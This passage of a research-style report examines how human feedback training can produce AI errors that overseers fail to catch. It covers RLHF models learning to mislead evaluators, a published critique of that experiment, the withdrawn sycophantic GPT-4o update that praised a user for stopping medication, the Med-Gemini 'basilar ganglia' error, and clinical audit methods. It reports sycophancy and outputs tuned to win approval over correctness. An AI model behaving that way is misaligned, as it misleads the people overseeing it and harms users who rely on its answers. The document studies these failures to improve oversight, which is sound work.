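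The crowdworkers had not written the prompts, so the agreeable response did not flatter them. Some may have shared the misconception, an explanation that Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement. That would fit the pattern, since a model trained on human writing will probably rate widespread misconceptions as more plausible. But the harder misconceptions may instead have been harder to refute. The researchers did not ask what the crowdworkers believed. The false responses were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had a model write 4,096 attempts and kept the one that scored highest.

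The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It scored the false response above a bare correction for 95% of misconceptions. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the false response, but for the hardest misconceptions the false response still scored higher 45% of the time. Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, while best-of-N sampling with the same reward model reduced others. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so this training cannot have been its only cause.

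A biased reward model doesn't prove that its raters were biased. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), researchers built pairs of answers that isolated particular features and found that preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. Developers who find a reward model favouring familiar falsehoods would therefore need to check the ratings to find out where the preference came from.

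The usual check on a reward model, how often it predicts people's choices, may not reveal bad ratings either. When Wu reversed 10% of the ratings at random, this accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the closest 30% of comparisons did far more damage than reversing the clearest 30%. A shared belief would probably also change ratings mostly on close comparisons.

### Approval without correctness

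In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers from before and after its training, on two tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge the program and could run it on tests they wrote. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

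Wen and colleagues trained the reading model separately with two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests supplied with the problem. This rule imitated the human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between the evaluators themselves.

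| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they aren't affected by changes in which questions it could answer. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They used the full three minutes in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model's remaining errors misled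 people far less often.

The trained reading model invented or selected evidence more convincingly and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model's incorrect programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The programs were also more convoluted, so evaluators relied on those tests instead of following the code.

One programming observation closely related to prior-matching errors is that evaluators often began by looking for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of them. Training seems to have removed errors where people looked and left them elsewhere. This resembles the earlier worked example, in which the errors that survived training were mostly those that raters tended to approve. However, the evaluators had expectations about where programs go wrong, not about the right answer. The evidence is also limited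 to examples and evaluators' explanations, with no count of each kind of error.

In the reading task, the wrong option was always the one people had voted the strongest distractor, so the errors were tempting by design. But the experiment didn't include weaker distractors for comparison or record what evaluators thought beforehand, so it can't show whether errors that matched their priors got past them more often.

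### Bugs in the training setup

On 1 December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll posted a critique, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, which ICLR later published as a blog post. They had planned to build on the paper's experiment but found serious problems in its code.

In the reading task, the code cut the passages so short during training that about 86 to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained usually couldn't work out the answer. The reward model saw the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage, so the reward couldn't depend on whether the passage supported the answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. Their trained models had also learned to give a single letter,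 either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full passage to both models, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and changed the prompts, partly so that the model reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the model or prompts as well as on the missing text.

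According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that these limits were intrinsic to the design, because human evaluators also work with limited information. The reply has some merit, since nobody can read a long passage carefully in three minutes. But even a hurried reader can look up a quotation in the passage, which a reward model cannot do without access to it. The original paper also described its training as standard practice and mentioned neither limit.

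The human judgments are still valid after the critique. The bugs affected how the models learned, but people did approve more of the trained models' wrong answers. The explanation for this has changed, because the reading experiment now looks like a test of the situation that Lang and colleagues analysed, in which the source of the reward can't see the relevant facts. The experiment shows that training in that situation can produce errors that people accept even with the passage in front of them, but it is not good evidence that ordinary RLHF does the same. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody has measured how convincing the corrected model's remaining errors are.

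The programming result is less certain. The experiment's code cut off around 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators struggled to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment. A plausible cause of the drop in familiar mistakes, independent of these limits, is that a program that crashes on an easy test earns no reward. But the drop was observed in one experiment with a model of 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The approval rates are weak evidence about today's models, which would get far more of these questions right.

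Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can create incentives to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. The next section describes a well-known case, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

### Do raters share beliefs?

These experiments bear on prior-matching errors only if many raters hold the same belief. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found very little agreement among three psychiatrists, even though they had trained together for 90 minutes on a scoring guide. They separately rated 360 AI responses to mental health prompts on eight criteria. Agreement was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when their scores show almost no consistent difference in quality between responses. It ranged from 0.087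 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor.

The lowest figure was for whether a response made the limits of AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2 out of 5 on this criterion, because they rarely stated that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The two applied different standards consistently, so their disagreement was not random error.

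If raters disagree in this way, their preferences partly cancel out, and training has no common belief to amplify. Jafari and colleagues worry instead about averages that match no expert's judgment. This is a problem for developers who train on such ratings, but it is different from errors that match overseers' priors.

The study is weaker evidence about beliefs on factual questions, such as whether muscle turns into fat, because how directive an AI should be with a suicidal person is partly a question of values. The psychiatrists also agreed poorly on correctness, with an intraclass correlation of 0.204, but this statistic can miss a shared mistake because it measures whether raters distinguish between responses in the same way. If all three psychiatrists had believed the same falsehood and every response had repeated it, they might have given every response the same high score for correctness,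 which would not have raised the correlation. Their scores were in fact fairly close, typically about half a point from the average of the three.

Some beliefs may also be common within one group of raters but not across all of them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite earlier research showing that how annotators disagree is often related to who they are. Raters recruited from one country or profession could therefore share a misconception that a broader group would not. Developers could check for this by asking raters factual questions before showing them any answers, which is much cheaper than training a model.

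### The missing experiment

No experiment described here starts with a known difference in people's factual beliefs and traces its effect on a trained model. Two come fairly close. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels that an AI had suggested, on a task with objective answers. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they left fewer wrong labels in place. This links an attitude people already had to the errors they accepted. But more than half of the annotators did not answer the attitude survey, and the researchers did not train a model on the corrected labels.

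The other is a training experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues in which AI judges took the place of human raters. They trained versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on grades from judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed a value such as supportiveness or social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with judges told to emphasise the value produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. This shows that a difference between judges can affect the model, but the judges differed in values rather than beliefs about facts, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

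| Experiment | Raters' beliefs or attitudes | Known right answers | Model trained on the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dandekar and colleagues | Changed by a video | No | Only in simulation |
| *Bias in the Loop* | Attitude to AI, from a survey | Yes | No |
| Sharma and colleagues, misconceptions | Not recorded | Yes | No |
| Wen and colleagues | Not recorded | Yes | Yes, on imitations of human judgment |
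| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, AI judges | Values set by instructions | Partly | Yes |

A direct test would need two groups of raters with opposite beliefs about a set of factual questions. Each group should be right on half of the questions, so that neither is better informed. An error that matches one group's prior would then contradict the other's. Researchers could compare how often the two groups miss the same error, so they wouldn't need to find two different errors that are equally hard to spot.

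Researchers could recruit people who already hold these beliefs, or randomly assign people to one of two partly false briefings and tell them afterwards what was false. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differ in education or in how carefully they work. Existing beliefs are probably held more firmly, and they are closer to real rating work. Either way, the researchers should record people's beliefs before showing them any answers.

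Both groups would then compare the same pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. The prompts would give no hint of what the user thinks, which rules out sycophancy. The answers would need to match in length and tone, given what Hosking and colleagues found about assertive wording. In a separate condition, raters could write the prompts themselves, to test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse.

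Researchers would train one reward model on each group's ratings, then use it to train a copy of the same base model under the same optimisation pressure. They would train a third copy on the verified answers to see what happens without either belief. The base model must sometimes give the right answer and sometimes the wrong one, so that training can reinforce either. Researchers should also repeat the training several times, since a difference between two single runs could be due to chance.

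The theory can be used to estimate roughly how large the effect should be. Suppose the base model makes a certain error 20% of the time and otherwise answers correctly. One group prefers the error in 65% of comparisons with the correct answer, and the other group prefers it in 35%. If the reward models learn these preferences exactly and β is 1, the error's frequency would rise to about 32% in the first group's model and fall to about 12% in the second's. A few hundred questions should be enough to detect a gap that large. At the dollar or more per human preference that Lambert quotes, 5,000 comparisons from each group would cost at least $10,000, not including training.

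The test should include new questions on which the same false belief leads to a different mistake. These would show whether the model has learned more than particular answers. New people from both groups should review the outputs. If training passes on beliefs as the theory predicts, each model will make more of the errors that match its own raters' priors, and reviewers who share those priors will approve more of these errors than other reviewers will.

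A negative result would also be informative if the researchers recorded each step. If the two groups gave the same ratings despite their different beliefs, the evidence in the answers probably outweighed their priors. If the ratings differed but the models did not, the difference was lost in training, and the reward models' scores would help show where.

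## Reports of errors in AI systems in use

In April 2025 OpenAI unintentionally ran part of the missing experiment when it used ratings from ChatGPT's users to train an update to GPT-4o, then the default model. The case had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence about causes, but it shows which checks the company relied on and how an error got past them.

### The GPT-4o update

The updated ChatGPT model praised users and endorsed bad ideas. CNN (2025) quoted a user who told the model they had stopped their medication and gone on a "spiritual awakening journey". The model replied: "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." Another user said they had valued a toaster above some cows and cats in a version of the trolley problem, and the model answered that this was "not 'wrong'", only revealing. Both examples come from the users themselves. Gerken reported in *Update that made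 ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that OpenAI declined to comment on the medication exchange but accepted that the model had been too flattering.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the update passed review. The update generally scored well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds that, according to four employees, these users were also more likely to come back daily. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

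Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user data.

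The update also trained the model with a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that users give to ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither statement gives figures for the effect of each change, so it isn't clear how much of the problem came from the votes.

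A paid rater usually judges an answer to somebody else's question and may not share the belief behind it. Here the user both held the belief and gave the reward, and Shapira and colleagues expect sycophancy to be worse in that situation. For example, a user convinced that stopping their medication was right decides whether the reply deserves a thumbs up. Users believe different things, so their votes need not favour any one falsehood, but the votes will favour agreement if most users like being agreed with. The A/B tests also counted thumbs-up votes, so a model that had learned to get them would tend to pass.

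Users noticed the problem almost at once. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it "has potential". The praise contradicted that user's prior, and anyone reading a stranger's conversation about medication was in a similar position. Someone who sincerely asked about their own business plan had less reason to complain, because praise fit what they already believed.

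This makes the case good evidence that people can easily spot agreement with a belief they don't hold. It is weaker evidence about errors that nearly everyone finds plausible. Many of the users' complaints were also about gushing praise rather than false statements.

### The "basilar ganglia"

Google announced Med-Gemini, a family of medical AI models, in May 2024. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), one of the accompanying papers, includes a report that the model wrote from a CT scan of a patient's head. The report lists an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" (an infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood). No part of the brain is called the basilar ganglia. The basal ganglia help control movement, and the basilar artery supplies the brainstem. Doctors typically treat problems in the two very differently, according to The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made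 up a body part* (2025).

The paper presented this report as correct and highlighted the infarct as a finding that the radiologist's report had missed. The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication. Google did not directly answer when The Verge asked why nobody had caught the mistake.

One likely reason is that "left basilar" is a normal phrase in radiology. Elsewhere in the paper, a radiologist's chest X-ray report mentions "left basilar atelectasis", a partial collapse at the base of the left lung. The paper's formal evaluation also wasn't designed to catch wrong words. A single radiologist compared 92 of the model's head and neck reports with the originals, judging which captured the important findings and whether each would lead to correct care. A reader who understood "basilar" as "basal" could give the report full marks on both criteria.

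Bryan Moore, a neurologist who also works on AI, spotted the error after seeing the authors promote the paper. He flagged it on LinkedIn and wrote to them. Google then changed the word to "basal" in its blog post without acknowledging the edit, and employees told Moore it was a typo. When he criticised the edit publicly, Google restored the original output with an explanation. In the caption, *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024) says that "basilar" is a common mis-transcription of "basal" which the model learned from its training data, and that the report's meaning is unchanged. The paper itself still contained the error when The Verge published its article.

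The doctors and researchers The Verge interviewed disagreed about how to describe the mistake. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought it was much more likely a hallucination than a typo, while Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician, thought it could be a typo or a meaningful difference. If Google's explanation is right, the model copied a mistake that people had made and left uncorrected in the reports it learned from.

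This is probably not a prior-matching error in the full sense, because nobody who checked the paper believed that the brain contains basilar ganglia. Any of the doctors would have said it doesn't if asked directly. The reviewers more likely expected "basal" and read what they expected, as people do with misspellings. Expectation hides the mistake in both cases, but the remedies differ. Software that checks anatomical terms against a dictionary would catch "basilar ganglia" but not a correctly spelled wrong diagnosis.

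The same line of the report could have contained an error that matched the overseers' priors. The paper was meant to show what the model could do, so an infarct that a radiologist had overlooked was a welcome finding. Google maintains that the infarct is real, and there is no evidence against this. Moore could see that the term was wrong just by reading it, but if the model had written "basal ganglia" and the infarct had not existed, he would have needed the full scan to find out.

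Medical records can contain serious mistakes. Maulin Shah, of the US hospital system Providence, told The Verge about a note in which somebody had accidentally recorded a positive cancer result as negative. An AI tool that read the notes repeated the false result, and Providence found the error when it analysed the tool. A doctor who had read the original note would have had no reason to question a summary that agreed with it.

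### GPT-4's reasoning about cancer notes

Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, searched systematically for errors by having GPT-4 answer questions about real cancer patients' notes and write out its reasoning. This was not part of anyone's care. Some questions asked for facts from the notes, and others asked for analysis or a recommendation. They developed a classification of errors from 600 answers about 40 patients with breast or pancreatic cancer, then applied it to 822 answers about 24 Mayo Clinic patients with prostate cancer.

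Reviewers looked for the earliest faulty step in each answer and classified it at three levels of detail. The first level was the broad type of error, such as a failure of comprehension or reasoning. The second was what had gone wrong, such as a false association or a missing step. The third was a specific label, such as confirmation bias, anchoring or a stark omission.

Reasoning errors occurred in 23% of interpretations according to the paper's summary, but in 19.7% according to its discussion, where reasoning accounted for 85.4% of all mistakes. These figures are consistent if about 23% of the answers contained an error of any kind, since 85.4% of 23.1% is 19.7%. Confirmation bias made up 31.6% of errors in the extraction and analysis tasks. Anchoring was the most common bias in recommendations.

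Reviewers scored 487 recommendations from 1 (potentially harmful) to 5 (clinically optimal) and compared them with US treatment guidelines to see whether faulty reasoning affected their quality. Recommendations with reasoning errors scored much lower and departed from the guidelines more often. Confirmation bias, anchoring and stark omissions were consistently associated with the lowest scores. Hindsight bias may explain part of this association, because someone who reads a harmful recommendation has a reason to look for bias in the reasoning behind it.

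Clinicians didn't approve these answers, so the experiment can't show why the answers would have looked right to them. Kenaston and colleagues tested three AI models as reviewers. On 120 answers in which people had found mistakes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human labels 26% of the time, or 44% when asked about each type of error separately. Some of the mismatches were disagreements about the type of error rather than missed errors.

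"Confirmation bias" here means that GPT-4 favoured its own first impression, which a reader will only sometimes share. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* illustrates anchoring with a patient known to have epilepsy who collapses. The heart tracing shows a dangerous block, but the model chooses seizure as the diagnosis. A doctor thinking of the epilepsy might approve that answer. Kenaston and colleagues did not record what each patient's doctor expected, so it is unknown how many of GPT-4's errors matched those expectations. They also hid the doctors' assessments and plans from the model. A model used in a hospital may be given these, and if it anchors on them, more of its errors will match the doctor's opinion.

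*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* simulated patients who had diagnosed themselves incorrectly and measured how many of each model's errors matched the patient's belief. The share ranged from 47% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 33% expected by chance.

All these models are old, and the GPT-4 version that Kenaston and colleagues used dates from 2023. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested 32 newer models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. The models had to request information one item at a time, over three rounds. An AI judge reviewed the written reasoning of 17 of them and flagged errors in 8.8% of 1,008 assessments. The rate was 1.7% for the three best models and 26.7% for the worst. Anchoring and premature closure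 were still among the most common errors.

The 23% and 8.8% figures come from different tasks and judges, so the drop between them doesn't measure progress. Within the experiment, more recent models performed better, and some recovered well from a poor start. Claude Opus 4.5 began with six diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right and had corrected all of them by the last round. Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. Not every failure to correct a diagnosis was anchoring, because the last round required a more precise answer than the first.

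The models' written reasoning could also look good when they had gathered too little information. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, often leaving important genetic results unread. Yet 91% of the assessments met a proposed standard for high-quality clinical reasoning. A reviewer who reads only the reasoning may not think of a test that the model never requested.

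### Errors that nobody caught

The GPT-4o and Med-Gemini errors became public because somebody objected. They were unusually easy to object to, since one model was absurdly flattering and the other named a body part that doesn't exist. Even errors like these can take a long time to enter the record. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164* dates the Med-Gemini mistake to May 2024, when the paper came out, but relies on a 2025 report from The Verge.

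Models with less conspicuous sycophancy can stay in use. OpenAI replaced the April update with a version from late March, partly to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding, and the March version again became the default for hundreds of millions of people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said so when he complained about "the last couple of" updates.

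The number of reports also depends on who is looking for problems. At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Reporters at The New York Times later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. That count is weak evidence of how many others there were, or of whether ChatGPT caused the crises.

Error reports tend to undercount errors that match reviewers' priors. Suppose an AI system makes 3,000 errors that match its reviewers' priors and 1,000 that contradict them. If reviewers catch 10% of the first kind and 80% of the second, they will report 300 prior-matching errors and 800 prior-contradicting ones. Anyone reading the reports would wrongly conclude that prior-contradicting errors were more common, when prior-matching errors were in fact three times as common. Readers can't work out the true numbers from the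 reports alone, because many combinations of error rates and detection rates could produce the same totals.

Reading every answer in a sample, as Kenaston and colleagues did, gives an error rate, but their reviewers could count only the mistakes they recognised. If GPT-4 made a false claim about a treatment and the reviewer also believed it, the reviewer would have marked the answer correct. To find such errors, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on a reader's opinion, such as what later happened to the patient.

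## Comparing error rates in hospital records and AI outputs

When a doctor decides not to test a breathless heart failure patient for a lung clot, the visit record rarely shows whether the decision was a mistake. Most such patients have no clot, and most doctors would have done the same. But if doctors test one group of these patients much less often than another, and the two groups later turn out to have had clots equally often, some of the decisions not to test were probably mistakes, even though nobody can say which.

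### When the triage note names heart failure

*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) made this comparison with records from 104 US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) facilities. The study covered 108,019 emergency visits between 2011 and 2018 by patients with heart failure who came in short of breath. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse wrote down the reason for the visit. The nurse's note mentioned heart failure in only 4.1% of visits. In the rest, it might read just "shortness of breath".

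| | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, among those tested | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Had a blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot found in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot found within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Ly and colleagues adjusted these figures for patients' age and sex, the severity of their heart failure and known risk factors for clots, such as recent surgery. They also compared visits to the same doctor, so the gap does not simply reflect cautious doctors seeing different patients from less cautious ones.

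Clots found within 30 days were about as common in patients whose notes mentioned heart failure as in other patients, so a lower risk of clots doesn't seem to explain why doctors tested them less. Without the 30-day figures, the lower rate of testing could be good judgment, because nurses might write "heart failure" when it is obviously the problem, and those patients might have fewer clots. Patients with such notes had lived with heart failure for longer, and fewer of them had cancer, a previous clot or a fast heart rate. The 30-day count includes clots found in the emergency department, so the similar totals suggest that doctors later found the clots they had missed there. Of the clots found within 30 days, doctors found about 7% during the visit when the note mentioned heart failure and about 21% when it didn't.

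Within the margin of error of the 30-day comparison, the true clot rate for patients whose notes mentioned heart failure could be anywhere from 0.23 percentage points lower than the rate for the others to 0.36 points higher. At the low end, these patients would have about a fifth fewer clots, which might justify part of the roughly one-third drop in testing, but not all of it. The figure for clots found during the visit also depends on very few patients. The unadjusted rates imply only about two such diagnoses in some 4,400 visits, compared with the ten or eleven expected at the rate for the other visits.

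Ly and colleagues assume that a clot keeps causing breathlessness until someone finds it. Their count would miss a clot that dissolved on its own or killed the patient without being diagnosed, and would wrongly include one that formed after the visit.

Ly and colleagues also can't show that the note itself influenced the doctor. A patient who tells the nurse that it's their heart failure again will probably tell the doctor the same thing. The doctor may have seen swelling in both legs, or the nurse may have known the patient from earlier visits, and neither would appear in the data. The researchers think anchoring accounts for only a small part of delayed diagnoses. They don't know whether the delays harmed anyone, and they warn that the results may not apply to other diseases or outside the VA, where 97.5% of these patients were men.

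This is still better evidence about ordinary practice than the vignette experiments, because nobody chose the cases to be misleading. In 1,000 visits with such a note, doctors would order 46 fewer tests for clots and find one or two fewer clots on the day, a difference that an emergency doctor would not detect from their own patients.

### Strokes that looked like headaches

Unlike Ly and colleagues, who started with an expectation they suspected of causing errors, Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues started with a disease and looked for the diagnoses patients had received when it was missed. For *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* (2014), they took 187,188 stroke admissions in nine US states in 2009 and looked for patients whom an emergency department had sent home in the previous 30 days. Discharges for dizziness came before a stroke admission 2.4 times as often as expected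 from emergency visits in general, and discharges for headache 1.9 times as often.

A stroke can cause dizziness or a headache but rarely causes back or abdominal pain, so Newman-Toker and colleagues used visits for back and abdominal pain as controls. Both kinds of visit were less common than expected before a stroke. They were also spread evenly over the month, while visits for dizziness and headache clustered in the few days before the stroke admission, a difference that coincidence would not produce.

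Researchers classed a stroke as probably missed if the patient had gone home with a diagnosis of harmless headache or dizziness. Probable misses made up 3.98% of stroke admissions at ages 18 to 44, 1.70% at 45 to 64, 0.91% at 65 to 74 and 0.59% at 75 and over. Doctors think of stroke as a disease of old age, so this pattern would arise if they looked for stroke less carefully in younger people.

It could also arise from sound reasoning, as Newman-Toker and colleagues acknowledge, because a dizzy 30-year-old is much less likely to be having a stroke. In the earlier example, where a doctor had time to check only 220 summaries, an accurate prior also left all the undetected errors among the expected answers.

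Newman-Toker and colleagues could only estimate that doctors had missed between 1.2% and 12.7% of strokes, or roughly 15,000 to 165,000 strokes and warning strokes a year in the US. The lower figure includes only patients who had been sent home with a diagnosis of headache or dizziness. It excludes patients whose strokes doctors mistook for other conditions, such as a stomach infection, and anyone who died at home or never came back. The upper figure includes every patient who had recently gone home with any diagnosis other than stroke, even if the earlier visit had nothing to do with the stroke. Some of the visits with other diagnoses also clustered just before the stroke admission, which suggests that the lower figure is too low.

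Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, reduced this uncertainty by estimating how many of the earlier visits were coincidental. They studied Americans aged 65 and over on Medicare, the public insurance programme. In 9.7% of 122,289 stroke admissions, an emergency department had sent the patient home in the previous 30 days. Among people in similar health, 4.0% had made such a visit in the 30 days before a randomly chosen date. Subtracting this background rate gives an estimate that emergency departments had missed the stroke in 5.7% of admissions.

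Lin and colleagues did the same for ten dangerous conditions, this time looking back nine days. They estimated that 3.2% of cases were missed overall, and 4.0% of lung clots. The share was highest for spinal abscess, at 15.6%, though this figure comes from only 395 admissions. A spinal abscess is rare and often causes back pain, which usually has a harmless explanation, so a doctor with reasonable expectations could easily miss it.

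### The SPADE method

Liberman and Newman-Toker (2018) turned this kind of analysis into a general method in *Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)*. The method uses records that hospitals and insurers already keep, and has roughly five steps.

1. Choose a dangerous disease that soon gets worse without treatment, and a symptom of it that usually has a harmless cause. Stroke and dizziness are the standard example.

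2. Look back from the disease. Take everyone admitted with a stroke, find those whom an emergency department had recently sent home, and check whether dizziness was more common at those visits than at emergency visits in general.

3. Look forward from the symptom. Take everyone who went home with a diagnosis of harmless dizziness, count how many had a stroke in the next month, and compare that with their normal risk.

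4. Check the timing. A minor stroke raises the risk of a major one most in the first few days, so strokes that follow a missed diagnosis should come soon after the visit and then tail off.

5. Repeat the analysis with pairs that should show no link. If heart attacks also increased after dizziness visits, the patients might simply be in poor health.

Looking back suggests which symptoms doctors misread, and looking forward tests this and measures how often they do. The two directions can give very different impressions of the same errors. Kerber, Sharp and Meurer, who studied patients of the Kaiser Permanente health system in Southern California, point out that few people have a stroke after an emergency visit for dizziness, so missed strokes must be infrequent. A doctor who tells dizzy patients that they aren't having a stroke will nearly always be right. But because few dizzy patients are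 having a stroke, a small error rate among them can still mean that doctors miss a substantial share of the strokes.

The method needs a lot of data. Liberman and Newman-Toker recommend at least 50 to 100 harmful outcomes, or about 5,000 to 50,000 visits if 0.2% to 2% of visits are followed by one. The National Quality Forum (NQF), a US body that endorses measures of healthcare quality, considered a proposal to score hospitals this way. Each hospital's score was the number of strokes in the 30 days after a diagnosis of harmless dizziness, minus the number expected from the same patients' stroke rate later in the year.

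According to NQF's *Measure Worksheet 3614*, at least a quarter of the 967 hospitals in the most recent data had scores below zero. A hospital can't miss a negative number of strokes, so chance must have affected many of the scores. Scores were unreliable for hospitals with fewer than 250 eligible patients in three years. At the stroke rates quoted in the worksheet, 250 patients would have about one or two strokes, or none.

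SPADE counts the harm that follows missed diagnoses, not the missed diagnoses themselves. Fewer than 20% of people with a minor or warning stroke have a major one within 90 days, so Liberman and Newman-Toker estimate that there are at least five missed diagnoses for every major stroke that follows one. SPADE also requires records that follow patients between hospitals. In one study they cite, 37% of patients with a missed brain haemorrhage went to a different hospital for their next visit, so the first hospital might never have learned of its mistake. An AI developer that sees only its own users' conversations has the same problem.

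In *Factors Associated With Potentially Missed Diagnosis of Appendicitis in the Emergency Department*, Mahajan, Basu and colleagues (2020) used the look-back method on 123,711 patients. Doctors may have missed appendicitis at first in 6.0% of adults overall, but in about 10% of those who had both abdominal pain and constipation. This looks like the effect of an expectation, because constipation offers a harmless explanation for the pain, but high rates of missed disease can also have other causes.

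However, the rate was about 22% among adults with no abdominal pain. These patients had no pain that could be wrongly explained, but they also lacked the most useful clue. Some diseases are missed because they are hard to recognise. Ly and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their patients all had the same symptom and the same known illness, and differed mainly in what the nurse had written.

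### A base-rate audit for AI

People who oversee an AI system can use the same approach. They would start with a conclusion that reviewers expect and that could hide something serious, such as "worsening heart failure" in a breathless patient. Then they would need an outside rate, which is a base rate for that conclusion, or for the alternative it might hide, from a source other than the AI system and its reviewers. The 30-day clot rate from Ly and colleagues, about 1.1% of patients, is a good candidate because it includes clots that the first doctor did not suspect.

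The auditors then count how often the approved outputs reach each conclusion in similar patients. Suppose the true rate of clots is 1.1% and the AI summaries report them in 0.6% of cases. In 1,000 cases, that is 6 clots instead of the expected 11. The standard error, which measures how much the count typically varies by chance, is √(1,000 × 0.011 × 0.989), or about 3.3, so the gap of 5 is about 1.5 standard errors. Even a system that reported clots at the right rate would give a count this low about 8% of the time.

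With 10,000 cases, the gap grows to 50 clots, but the standard error grows only to about 10.4. A gap of about 4.8 standard errors would almost never occur by chance. The auditors would need about 2,900 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at this rate at the usual 5% significance level.

Checking common conclusions takes far fewer cases. In the earlier example, a tool attributes 95% of breathlessness to the heart when the true figure is 85%. With only 100 cases, that gap is 2.8 standard errors.

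These calculations treat the outside rate as exact. If the auditors had estimated the 1.1% from another 10,000 patients, the gap of 4.8 standard errors would shrink to about 3.9. The outside rate also has to suit the hospital's patients. A rate from VA patients with an average age of 72 may be wrong for a city hospital that treats younger people.

An overall gap could arise because the system is bad at finding clots. To test whether expectations are to blame, the auditors should compare subgroups in which reviewers have different expectations. For instance, they could separate patients whose referrals mention heart failure from those whose referrals mention only breathlessness, and find an outside rate for each group. If the summaries report too few clots only in the first group, the mention of heart failure is a plausible cause.

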